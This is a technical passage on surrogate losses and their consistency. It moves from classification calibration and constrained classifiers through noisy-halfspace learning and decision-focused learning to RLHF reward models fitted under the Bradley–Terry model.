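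- logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy written in terms of the margin;
- exponential loss, e^(−m), which the AdaBoost algorithm minimises.

At a margin of −2, hinge loss is 3, logistic loss is 2.13 and exponential loss is 7.39, so exponential loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the other two.

Write φ for any loss of this kind, and η for the chance that the label at a given input is positive. The expected loss of a score a at that input is

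C(a, η) = ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a).

The loss is calibrated if, whenever η differs from ½, every score that minimises C has the sign of the more likely label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, showed that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and has a negative slope there. All three losses meet this condition. For exponential loss, the best score is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive when η exceeds ½. Since η can be recovered from this score, minimising the loss also estimates η. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, interprets classification with convex losses in general as probability estimation.

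When the scores are unrestricted, the minimiser of a calibrated surrogate also minimises the error rate, and near-minimisers do nearly as well. The excess error is at most the excess loss for hinge loss, and √(2 × excess loss) for logistic and exponential loss. An excess loss of 0.0001 allows an excess error of up to 0.0001 with hinge loss and about 0.014 with the other two.

The guarantee assumes that the class contains a best classifier, one that no function of any kind can beat on error. In the October 2026 revision of *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov prove that this is exactly what is needed when a restriction applies only to the answers and leaves the scores otherwise free. If the form of the score is also restricted, having a best classifier in the class may not be enough. This happens in the earlier example with inputs 0, 1 and 10, even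 though squared error is calibrated and some linear units separate the data.

### Ranking classifiers by a gap at each input

A lender might require that a better credit record never turn an approval into a refusal, regardless of the repayment data. If the best unrestricted classifier breaks this rule, the goal is to find the best one that obeys it.

Kitagawa and colleagues begin with a single input. They limit scores to the range from −1 to 1, which rules out no set of answers. Let C⁺(η) be the lowest expected loss with a score of zero or more, and C⁻(η) the lowest with a negative score, or the limit if no score attains it. The gap between them,

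ΔC(η) = C⁺(η) − C⁻(η),

is the price of answering "positive" instead of "negative" at that input. For a calibrated loss it is negative when η is above ½ and positive when η is below it.

Next, they add up the inputs. Let p(x) be the probability of input x and G the set of inputs that a classifier calls positive. Once G is fixed, the best score at each input can be chosen separately, so the lowest surrogate loss for that set of answers is

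S(G) = Σ p(x)·ΔC(η(x)) + a constant,

where the sum runs over the inputs in G. The error rate has the same structure:

R(G) = Σ p(x)·(1 − 2η(x)) + another constant.

When we compare two classifiers, the constants cancel and only the inputs on which they disagree matter. So if ΔC(η) is a fixed positive multiple of 1 − 2η, the surrogate ranks every pair of classifiers as the error rate does. This holds for any data and any class of classifiers, even one with no best member.

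Hinge loss satisfies the condition because it is linear over the range where the scores lie. For a score a between −1 and 1, its expected value is 1 + (1 − 2η)a. When η is above ½, the best non-negative score is 1, with an expected loss of 2 − 2η, while the best negative scores approach 0, where the expected loss is 1. The gap is 2η − 1. The same calculation gives 1 − 2η when η is below ½.

Proportionality is also necessary. If a loss lacks it, then for some pair of inputs the ratio of the two gaps differs from the ratio of the two values of 1 − 2η. When the ratio of the inputs' probabilities falls between these two numbers, the surrogate ranks some pair of classifiers in the wrong order. Of the losses that Kitagawa and colleagues compare (hinge, exponential, logistic, squared and truncated squared), only hinge has a proportional gap. The others have curved gaps. With t = |1 − 2η|, the size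 of the gap is t² for squared loss and 1 − √(1 − t²) for exponential loss. Both give too much weight to inputs whose labels are nearly certain, relative to those whose labels are closer to even.

### Three inputs and a rule that answers must not decrease

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* illustrates the problem with three inputs, 0, 1 and 2, which occur with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their labels are positive with probabilities 0.85, 0.3 and 0.8. With no restriction on the classifier, the best one predicts positive at 0 and 2 and is wrong 24% of the time. Minimizing exponential loss gives this classifier, with scores of 0.87, −0.42 and 0.69, as does minimizing hinge loss, with scores of 1, −1 and 1.

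Now require that the answer never switch from positive to negative as the input increases. This excludes the best classifier and leaves four sets of answers. The best of these is "positive only at 2", with an error rate of

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.17 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.38.

Always answering "positive" gives

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.44.

For exponential loss, an input with a score of the better sign contributes 2√(η(1 − η)), which is 0.714, 0.917 and 0.8 at the three inputs. If the restriction forces the other sign, the best available score is at or just below zero, where the loss is 1. The totals are

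positive only at 2: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.917 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.898

always positive: 0.2 × 0.714 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.883.

Minimising exponential loss therefore yields "always positive", the worse rule. For hinge loss, a score of the better sign costs twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, and one of the other sign again costs 1:

positive only at 2: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62

always positive: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

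| Positive at | Error rate | Hinge loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.958 |
| 2 only | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.898 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.883 |

Every hinge loss in the table is the error rate plus 0.24, so both measures rank the rules the same way. The two best rules disagree only at inputs 0 and 1. Under the error rate and hinge loss, the gap at input 0 is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times the gap at input 1. The ratio is 3.4 under exponential loss, 3.3 under logistic loss and 3.1 under squared loss. Because input 1 is 2.5 times as common as input 0, being right at input 0 matters more only when the ratio is above 2.5. This is true of all three curved losses, so minimising any of them selects the wrong rule.

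This class of classifiers is not convex, because only the signs of the scores are restricted. The scores (1, 0, 1) and (−1, −0.5, 1) are both allowed, but their average, (0, −0.25, 1), is not, because its signs are positive, negative and positive (counting 0 as positive). A local search can therefore miss the global minimum. Descent on exponential loss that starts with negative scores at 0 and 1 and stays within the class ends with f(0) just below zero and a loss of about 0.898. This loss is higher than at the global minimum, but the error rate is lower, at 38% instead of 44%. As in the two-well example with a tilt of −0.3x, an optimiser that found the global minimum of the surrogate would do worse on the true objective.

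### When the form of the score is restricted too

The lack of convexity also removes the main computational advantage of hinge loss. One remedy is to require that the scores themselves never decrease, which gives a convex class and still allows all four sets of answers. Kitagawa and colleagues show that minimising hinge loss over this smaller class still finds the best rule. They show the same for any other class that meets two conditions. First, moving the threshold of any allowed function from zero to any other level between −1 and 1 gives an allowed set of answers. Second, for every allowed set of answers, the class contains the step function that equals 1 on that set and −1 elsewhere.

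The conditions work because, for scores between −1 and 1, hinge loss is the error rate added up over thresholds:

hinge loss of f = ∫ R({x : f(x) ≥ t}) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

The range has length 2, so the hinge loss is twice the average error rate over all thresholds. Under the first condition, no threshold gives a lower error than the best allowed rule, so the hinge loss cannot fall below twice that rule's error. Under the second, a step function reaches this bound. In the example, the minimum is 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, at scores of −1, −1 and 1.

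Linear functions fail the second condition because no straight line passes through −1, −1 and 1. Suppose that the scores must lie on a line that does not slope downwards. The score at 1 is then the average of the other two, and the hinge loss simplifies to

1 − 0.04·f(0) − 0.08·f(2).

The hinge loss is lowest when both scores are 1, so the minimiser is the flat line f = 1. This line always predicts positive, with a hinge loss of 0.88 and an error rate of 44%. A line that gives the right answers has a hinge loss of at least about 0.96. It gets closest to that bound by rising from −1 at input 0 through just below zero at input 1 to 1 at input 2. For thresholds between −1 and about 0, that line calls both 1 and 2 positive, which is wrong 58% of the time. The line has the best error rate at the threshold in use, but its hinge loss also includes the errors of the poor rules it gives at other thresholds.

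The surrogate and the class are both convex, so this failure occurs at the global minimum. Allowing scores outside the range from −1 to 1 does not change the solution. Linear classifiers can fail in the same way when trained on noisy halfspaces, where a linear rule generates the labels and some are then flipped.

However, exponential loss also finds the right rule in this example when the scores can be any non-decreasing function of the input. Without that restriction, input 0 would get a higher score than input 1, so the restricted minimiser gives them the same score. Given that the input is one of these two, the label is positive with probability (0.17 + 0.15)/0.7 = 0.457, which is below 1/2, so their shared score is negative. The theorem about hinge loss concerns a guarantee for every restriction on the answers when the scores are otherwise free, so it does not imply that the other losses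 fail over every convex class.

The guarantee for non-decreasing scores also requires an exact minimum, which is a weakness for local search. In a counterexample from *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, two inputs are equally likely, the first is always positive, the second is always negative, and scores may not decrease. Every flat function minimises the hinge loss, at 1, and errs 50% of the time. Scores of −0.01 and 0.01 have a hinge loss of 1.01 but get every answer wrong. An optimiser that stops just short of the minimum can therefore do much worse than the minimum itself. For non-decreasing scores, Kitagawa and colleagues avoid the problem by solving a linear programme, which gives an exact minimum. Drawing the threshold at random between −1 and 1 may also help, since by the threshold formula the expected error is then half the hinge loss, or 50.5% for these scores.

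They applied the linear programme to 9,223 people in a US job-training experiment, with each person's loss weighted by earnings. The rule for offering training had to favour people with less education and lower previous earnings. On held-out data, its estimated gain in earnings, net of cost, was $626 per person, compared with $67 for offering training to everyone. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that either policy helps.

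Limiting the size of the weights can have a similar effect even when the class contains a best classifier. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number changes none of its answers. Vijaykumar and Reich (2022), in *Classification as Direction Recovery*, point out that limiting the length of the weight vector therefore excludes no set of answers, though it may exclude the surrogate's unrestricted minimiser. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, least squares with such a limit shrinks the weights without changing their direction, and the answers stay optimal. If the features are correlated, the direction can change. For example, if two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, only the first affects the label, and the limit acts as a penalty of 0.2 on squared length, then the weights point along (0.7, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), an error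 of about 16 degrees that disappears as the limit is relaxed.

### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, study guarantees that take the allowed class, H, into account. An H-consistency bound has the form

excess error + M(error) ≤ Γ(excess surrogate + M(surrogate)).

Both excesses are relative to the best function in H, not the best of all functions. Γ is increasing, with Γ(t) = t for hinge loss and Γ(t) = √(2t) for exponential and logistic loss. The bound must hold for every function in H and every data distribution.

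The minimizability gap M is the extra expected loss from having to use one function in H for every input. For a given loss, it equals the lowest expected loss that a single function in H can achieve over all inputs, minus the average loss when the best function in H is chosen separately for each input. In the three-input example, the best allowed rule has an error rate of 0.38, while choosing the best answer at each input separately gives 0.24, so the gap for the error rate is 0.14. For hinge loss, the best line gives 0.88 and the best separate scores give 0.48, so the gap over lines is 0.40.

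At the surrogate's minimum over H, the excess surrogate is zero, so the bound on the excess error becomes Γ(M(surrogate)) − M(error). The table compares this bound with the actual excess for three versions of the class.

| Allowed scores | Surrogate | Lowest surrogate loss | Minimizability gap | Bound on excess error | Actual excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the signs must not decrease | hinge | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
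| Only the signs must not decrease | exponential | 0.883 | 0.042 | 0.149 | 0.06 |
| Scores must not decrease | hinge | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Scores must not decrease | exponential | 0.937 | 0.096 | 0.299 | 0 |
| Non-decreasing straight lines | hinge | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Non-decreasing straight lines | exponential | 0.992 | 0.151 | 0.409 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the two minimizability gaps are equal and cancel, which guarantees the best rule. In the other rows, the bound is valid but loose. The size of the surrogate's gap does not by itself predict failure, since exponential loss fails with a gap of 0.042 while hinge loss succeeds with a gap of 0.28.

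The gap is zero if H contains every function. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that it is zero whenever one function in H achieves the lowest available expected loss at almost every input. If each input determines its label, that function generally has to give all positive inputs one score and all negative inputs another. A linear function followed by a steep sigmoid can come close to doing this when a flat boundary separates the classes.

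The minimizability gap is never larger than the approximation error, which is the difference between the lowest expected loss in H and the lowest over all functions, and it can be much smaller. Suppose that H contains every function with scores between −3 and 3, and that each input determines its label. The lowest exponential loss in H is e^(−3), while unbounded scores can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the approximation error is about 0.05. The minimizability gap is zero because a single function in H achieves the lowest available loss at every input.

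These guarantees must include some version of the gap. A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold when all the probability is on one input, where there are no trade-offs between inputs. Averaging these single-input bounds over a real distribution produces the two gap terms. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a later treatment of H-consistency, concludes that under general assumptions, any bound between the two excesses for an arbitrary class must include these terms. Minimising the surrogate removes only the part of the bound that depends on the optimiser.

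Mao and colleagues also explain the square root. For convex surrogates that are smooth and curved at zero, choosing the right sign at an input lowers the surrogate loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to t² as η approaches ½, where t is again |1 − 2η|. It lowers the error by an amount that shrinks only in proportion to t. A small excess surrogate loss can therefore accompany a much larger excess error. The same curvature caused the wrong ranking in the three-input example.

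*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) removes the square root from the bound while keeping the loss smooth. The loss is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly on either side. Its bound is linear, like that of hinge loss, and if scores stay between −1 and 1, the loss also ranks restricted classifiers as hinge loss does. On a standard set of small images with some labels corrupted, it beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. However, the bound still contains the minimizability gaps, so the loss can still fail when the class is restricted to straight lines.

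### What richer models fix

Failures caused only by the form of the scores disappear once the models are flexible enough. In the three-input example without any restriction on the answers, no straight line gives the best classifier, but the parabola 2(x − 1)² − 1 takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at the three inputs and lowers the error to 24%. More generally, *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) proves that several types of support vector machine with suitable kernels approach the lowest possible error on every classification task as the data grow. These kernels let the classifier fit very flexible functions.

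If law or policy restricts the answers, more flexible scores cannot remove the restriction, and the best possible error stays at 38%. More flexibility can also increase the error. Allowing all non-decreasing scores instead of only straight lines lowers the minimum exponential loss from 0.992 to 0.937 and the error from 44% to 38%. Requiring only that the signs of the scores not decrease lowers the loss further, to 0.883, but raises the error back to 44%.

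Flexibility doesn't repair a loss that is not calibrated either. One version of hinge loss for several classes charges nothing only if the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1. Suppose that three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input. Equal scores give an expected loss of 1. Raising the score of the likeliest class by an amount d of up to 1 gives

0.4(1 − d) + 0.6(1 + d) = 1 + 0.2d,

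which is higher. The unrestricted minimum is a three-way tie, which reveals nothing about which class is likeliest. A model that can produce any scores at all will still learn the tie.

Many surrogates for pairwise ranking are consistent when every function is allowed, but Mao and colleagues report an earlier result that these surrogates have no meaningful H-consistency bound over linear models or neural networks whose scores cannot change too abruptly between nearby inputs. Reward models also learn from pairs, but the guarantees for their preference loss depend on how people choose.

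When the target is wrong, enlarging the class can increase the true error. In the three-input example, suppose that the true chance of a positive label at input 0 is 0.15 but that annotators' mistakes make it appear to be 0.85. Hinge loss over non-decreasing scores still yields "positive only at 2", whose true error rate is now 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 24%. With no restriction on the scores, the minimiser also predicts "positive" at 0, because most of the annotators' labels there are positive, and the true error rises to 0.17 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 38%. The minimizability gap is zero in this case, and the minimiser fits the annotators' labels as well as any classifier can.

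## Non-convex surrogates designed to have no bad stopping points

The global minimum of a convex surrogate can be poor under the true objective, so some researchers use a non-convex surrogate that resembles the error rate more closely and prove that every point where the search can stop is good.

The best-studied case is the halfspace, a linear rule that outputs "yes" when w·x is positive. Here a halfspace w* generates the labels, and an adversary then corrupts a small share of them. No halfspace reproduces the resulting labels, so the class is now restricted. We write opt for the lowest error rate any halfspace achieves on them.

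### A sigmoid in place of the error count

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, train on the surrogate

L(w) = E[S(−y·(w·x)/‖w‖)], where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/σ)).

Dividing by the length of w makes the loss depend only on the direction of w, so the argument of S is an example's distance from the boundary, positive on the wrong side. The width σ sets how sharply the loss changes at the boundary. An example on the boundary has a loss of 0.5, one 3σ away on the wrong side has a loss of 0.95, and one 3σ away on the right side has a loss of 0.05. As σ shrinks, L approaches the error rate.

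The slope of S is steepest at the boundary and decreases on both sides. At a distance of 5σ it is less than 3% of its peak, so a mislabelled example far away has almost no influence. The same flatness trapped the tanh unit in the 125-example construction. Here, assumptions about the inputs prevent this. The features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. In every two-dimensional projection, the density stays above a fixed level near the origin and below a fixed level everywhere, and its tails are not too heavy. These conditions, which Gaussian inputs satisfy, ensure that every boundary through the origin has plenty of examples close to it.

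### One noise pattern against every convex loss

The slope of a convex loss can't shrink as a misclassified example gets farther from the decision boundary, so the most distant mislabelled examples have the most influence on the fit. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound. For standard Gaussian inputs, they construct a single pattern of flipped labels, all far from the origin. Under this pattern, every convex loss that never increases with the margin, including hinge, logistic and exponential loss, has its minimum at a halfspace whose error rate is at least of order opt·√log(1/opt). The bound applies to the population loss, so more data would not help.

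A simplified version with two inputs shows the mechanism. The target is the halfspace x₂ > 0. All labels within a distance Z of the origin are correct, but beyond Z they follow the sign of x₁, so half of them are wrong. Flipping all the distant labels would not tilt the boundary, because the errors would be symmetric about the target's direction. With Z = 2.80, 1% of all labels are wrong, and the target is still the best halfspace. Squared error is the easiest convex loss to solve here, because its best weights point along the average of y·x. That direction is 3.0 degrees from the target's and gives an error rate of 2.6%.

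The logarithm arises because flips that affect only a small share of Gaussian inputs can begin at a distance of roughly √(2·log(1/opt)), and each flipped example influences the fit in proportion to its distance. The penalty grows slowly as opt shrinks: in the simplified version, squared error has 2.6 times the best error rate when opt is 1%, 3.2 times when it is 0.01%, and 3.7 times when it is one in a million. Heavier tails increase the penalty because the same share of flips can lie much further out.

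| Tails of the input distribution | Convex losses: error at least of order | Value at opt = 0.01%, ignoring constants | Sigmoid loss: error at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | 0.03% | opt |
| Exponential | opt·log(1/opt) | 0.09% | opt |
| Density falling as 1/r^(2+s), with s = 3 | opt^(1−1/s) | 0.2% | opt |

On the simplified pattern with 1% of labels wrong, the sigmoid loss with σ = 0.1 has its minimum only 0.2 degrees from the target, where the error rate is 1.1%.

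### Where the gradient can vanish

The sigmoid's guarantee applies to stationary points, so it does not require the search to find a global minimum. Let θ be the angle between a candidate w and the best halfspace w*. Let R and U describe the inputs: in any two-dimensional projection, the density is at least 1/U within a distance R of the origin and at most U anywhere. For small enough σ, the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that the length of the gradient at w is at least

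R²/(16U) − 2Uσ²/sin²θ − 2√(2U·opt/σ).

The positive term is the pull towards w* from correctly labelled examples near the candidate's boundary. The term in opt is the most that corrupted labels can subtract from this pull. The term in σ²/sin²θ accounts for correctly labelled examples that pull away from w*.

A ramp loss, which rises in a straight line across a band of width σ around the boundary and is flat elsewhere, is the easiest way to see why such surrogates exist. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a warm-up. Only examples inside the band affect the gradient. If θ is the angle between the current boundary and the true one, the examples that turn the boundary the wrong way all lie within σ/(2·tan θ) of the band's centre, measured along the band. At an angle of 10 degrees, that distance is 0.28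 for σ = 0.1. For σ = 1 it is 2.8, which covers nearly the whole band when the inputs are Gaussian.

If σ is small compared with θ but large compared with opt, the positive term dominates. The gradient norm then exceeds a fixed constant at every candidate whose angle to w* differs from both 0 and 180 degrees by more than a constant multiple of σ. Setting σ to a suitable multiple of opt gives an angle of order opt, and hence an error rate of order opt.

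The exception near 180 degrees is unavoidable. Reversing w turns every correct answer into a mistake, and since S(−t) = 1 − S(t), the surrogate satisfies L(−w) = 1 − L(w). If w is a minimum, −w is therefore a maximum, and the gradient is zero at both. The worst possible rule can thus be a stationary point. Noise in the updates would usually push the search away from a maximum, but the theorem guarantees only that some point on the path has a small gradient, and that point could be near the maximum.

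The algorithm for Massart noise in the second paper runs stochastic gradient descent, using one new example per step and rescaling w to length 1 after each step. At the end it lists every w it has visited together with every −w, counts the mistakes each makes on fresh examples, and returns the one with the fewest. The error count works well for choosing from a finite list, although it is useless for guiding small steps. The procedure for adversarial noise also chooses from a list by error count, but as written it lists only the visited points, so the reversed ones need to be added.

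### Choosing the width

A very wide sigmoid behaves like a convex loss. When σ is much larger than the typical distance of an example from the boundary, S is almost a straight line over the data, so distant examples regain their influence. On the simplified pattern, the minimum moves back to 3.0 degrees from the target as σ grows, and its error rate is 2.6%, the same as with squared error.

A very narrow sigmoid depends on too few examples, and an adversary can corrupt most of them. With two Gaussian inputs, a candidate at right angles to the target is wrong about half the time. Flipping every label within 1.1σ of the candidate's boundary cancels the gradient at the candidate. When σ = 0.01, this requires flipping only 0.9% of the labels. Flipping 1.2% reverses the gradient there and creates a local minimum nearby. Requiring opt to be small relative to σ rules out such corruption.

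Since opt is unknown in practice, Diakonikolas and colleagues run the descent for each width in a grid and keep the halfspace with the fewest mistakes. The whole procedure uses on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the extra error the user will accept.

The constants in the proof are too pessimistic for practical use. For Gaussian inputs, the best choice of R and U requires σ to be at least about 30 million times opt. The lemma then excludes angles only if fewer than about one label in four billion is wrong. At higher noise rates, the theorem holds only because its unspecified constant is so large that any halfspace satisfies the bound. The result therefore establishes how the error scales as opt approaches zero. The 1.1% in the simplified example suggests that the surrogate does much better than the proof guarantees, at least on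 that pattern.

Massart noise is milder, and only the upper limit on σ remains. In this model, each label flips at random with a probability that may vary between inputs but never exceeds some η below ½. Correct labels are therefore in the majority at every input, so no pattern of flips can cancel the gradient near the boundary. In the Massart-noise paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that any sufficiently small σ works and that the search can get arbitrarily close to the target, although a smaller σ requires more steps. This gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces with Massart noise under all log-concave input distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

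### Without assumptions on the inputs

All of this relies on a spread of examples near every possible boundary. For example, suppose the data consist of three inputs, all labelled "yes": (−1, 10) with 99% of the probability, and (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5) with 0.5% each. The direction 8.5 degrees anticlockwise from (1, 0) classifies all three correctly, but with σ = 0.02 the surrogate has a local minimum almost exactly at (1, 0), where the error rate is 99%. The common input lies 50σ on the wrong side, where the sigmoid is flat, and rotating the boundary slightly either way increases the loss on one of the rare inputs. Minimising cross-entropy would separate these data from any starting point, so the convex surrogate is the better choice here.

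Convex losses can also fail when the input distribution is unrestricted. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that for any decreasing convex loss of the margin there is a distribution on which the minimiser misclassifies a share min{η/(8γ), ½} of the inputs, where η bounds the noise rate and γ is the smallest distance between an input and the target's boundary. With η = 1% and γ = 0.0025, this share is one half. In one of their constructions, a few wrong labels on an input far from the boundary affect the loss more than the correct labels on an input close to it. The minimiser therefore misclassifies the closer input, which can carry half of the probability.

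Those theorems concern minimisers of convex losses. The 2020 Massart-noise paper uses the same constructions to conclude more broadly that, for any loss function, there are examples with stationary points far from the target. If so, no choice of surrogate can remove the need for the assumption about the inputs.

Diakonikolas and colleagues still obtain a guarantee by using convex losses differently. They minimise one, keep the resulting classifier's predictions only for inputs far from its decision boundary, where they prove the error is close to η or lower, and repeat the process on the remaining inputs. The combined rule has an error rate of at most η + ε for any input distribution. However, η is only an upper limit on the noise, and opt may be far below it. They also show that using another convex loss in the same scheme would not improve the order of this guarantee.

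### When the true objective has many local maxima

A true objective can be smooth enough for gradient methods and still have poor local optima. In a one-step decision problem, a policy observes a context, chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. A common choice is a softmax policy, which gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues prove in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* that the true expected reward of such a policy can have exponentially many local maxima, even with a single context, known rewards and scores linear in the weights.

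The construction starts with five actions whose rewards are 1, 2, −1, 2 and 1. A single weight w gives them scores of 2w, w, 0, −w and −2w. The expected reward is 1 at w = 0, rises to 1.106 at w ≈ ±1.38, and falls back towards 1 as w grows in either direction. Repeating this block t times, with a separate weight for each copy, gives 2^t local maxima, one for every combination of signs, so twenty copies give about a million.

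These maxima all have the same value, so the theorem shows how many there are but not that any of them is bad. Chen and colleagues note that a small perturbation could raise one above the rest, but the others would then be only slightly worse. A larger change can produce a bad maximum. With rewards of 1, 2, −5, 4 and 1, the single block has a peak of 1.30 near w = −1.5 and a lower peak of 1.04 near w = 2.5, and gradient ascent from w = 0.5 ends at the lower one.

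To build their surrogate, Chen and colleagues first add a small bonus, of strength τ, to the expected reward for spreading probability over the actions. With this bonus, the best policy p chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), and its expected reward is at most τ·log K below the maximum, where K is the number of actions. Counting the bonus, any policy π falls short of p by τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to p, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is not convex in the scores, but swapping π and p makes it convex. Adding a squared-error term then gives a strongly convex surrogate that is calibrated for the expected reward with the bonus.

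As with classification, calibration assumes unrestricted scores, but in the five-action example the scores depend on a single weight, w. The rewards are symmetric and the scores change sign with w, so the convex surrogate is symmetric about w = 0 and has its only minimum there, where the true expected reward is lowest. The surrogate removes both local maxima, but minimizing it gives an expected reward of 1, whereas ascent on the true reward from any finite start other than w = 0 reaches 1.106.

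The surrogate helped in larger models, though apparently for a different reason. Chen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a reward of 1 for the right class. Maximising expected reward directly gave a test error of 19.9%, compared with 10.7% for the swapped divergence and 10.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. After much longer training, every method except squared error reached about 6.5%, so the direct method had stalled on a plateau rather than at a bad local maximum.

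### Surrogates for predictions that feed into decisions

In decision-focused learning, a model predicts costs, such as travel times on roads, and a solver picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost. The true objective is the actual cost of that decision. Like an error count, it is piecewise constant, so training needs a surrogate.

Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, give a small example in which three options have true costs of 1, 2 and 2, and the model can predict only (10, 1.1, 1) or (1, 3, 100). The second prediction leads to the best option, but minimizing squared error selects the first because it is numerically much closer to the true costs. They state that SPO+, a widely used convex surrogate for decisions, also selects the first. By their formula, though, the SPO+ loss is 20 for the first prediction and 1 for the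 second, so SPO+ selects the correct one here.

Their alternative sets a target β for the true average cost. The surrogate is the lowest predicted cost among decision rules that meet the target, minus the lowest predicted cost among all rules. With β = 1, the surrogate is 10 − 1 = 9 for the first prediction and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. It is zero when the rule with the lowest predicted cost meets the target. Bennouna and colleagues prove that if β equals the lowest true average cost that the class can achieve, and a mild uniqueness condition holds, the surrogate and the true objective have the same minimisers among models whose predictions are not zero. Since the best value of β is unknown, they propose a line search over β.

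This surrogate is not convex, but for linear models every stationary point is a global minimum. This is because doubling the parameters θ doubles every predicted cost and therefore the surrogate. For any smooth function that scales this way, the inner product of θ with the gradient equals the function's value, so the gradient can vanish only where the surrogate is zero, its lowest possible value. The same property creates a useless minimum at θ = 0, where every predicted cost is zero and the predictions don't distinguish between decisions. Gradient flow also shortens θ whenever the surrogate is positive, which can move the search towards that point. The guarantee about stationary points doesn't rule this out, so Bennouna and colleagues adjust their smoothing of the surrogate to make descent end elsewhere.

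*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* gives up the guarantee about stationary points in exchange for closeness to the true objective. Let V(t) be the lowest total cost under predicted costs t. If the actual costs are y, the actual cost of the chosen decision equals the rate at which V changes as t moves in the direction of y. The surrogate estimates this rate with a small step h:

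(V(t) − V(t − hy))/h.

In the three-option example with h = 0.1, the surrogate is 2 for the first prediction and 1 for the second, which are the true costs of the resulting decisions. With only two possible decisions, it reduces to a ramp whose width depends on h, like the warm-up loss for halfspaces.

With suitable h and smoothly distributed predictions, the surrogate's global minimiser approaches the best policy in the class as the amount of data grows, even when the class is restricted. Finding that minimiser is NP-hard in the worst case. In experiments on shortest paths through a 5 × 5 grid, gradient descent on the surrogate did about as well as the convex methods and did not seem to get stuck. However, each run started from the SPO+ solution, so the experiments did not test arbitrary starting points.

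## What a well-fitted reward model leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses two surrogates in sequence. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs by minimising a logistic loss. They then train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, which stands in for human judgement. A low loss in the first stage does not guarantee a good policy from the second, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

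### From comparisons to a reward

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output y a score r(y) and assumes that

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A 1-point lead in score means people choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead means 95%. If a person chose y₁ over y₂, the fitting loss on that comparison is −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), which is the logistic loss with the difference in scores as the margin. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither these probabilities nor the loss.

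If people choose by this rule and the reward model can express any scores, the minimiser recovers the true reward up to that constant. If the model can express only some scores, its expected loss still converges to the lowest in its class as comparisons accumulate, provided that rewards are bounded and the comparisons keep coming from the same distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this convergence.

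The second stage trains the policy π to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, so a smaller β lets the policy move further.

### When people do not choose by the rule

A reward model can fail because its class is too small, as the results on convex surrogates showed. Differences between raters and choices that don't follow the assumed choice rule remain problems even if the model can express any scores.

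Suppose 70% of raters prefer output A to output B by 1 point and the other 30% prefer B by 4 points. B's average rating is therefore 0.5 points higher. But if raters choose with logistic probabilities, A wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.07. If the true objective is the average rating, minimizing the surrogate loss ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this.

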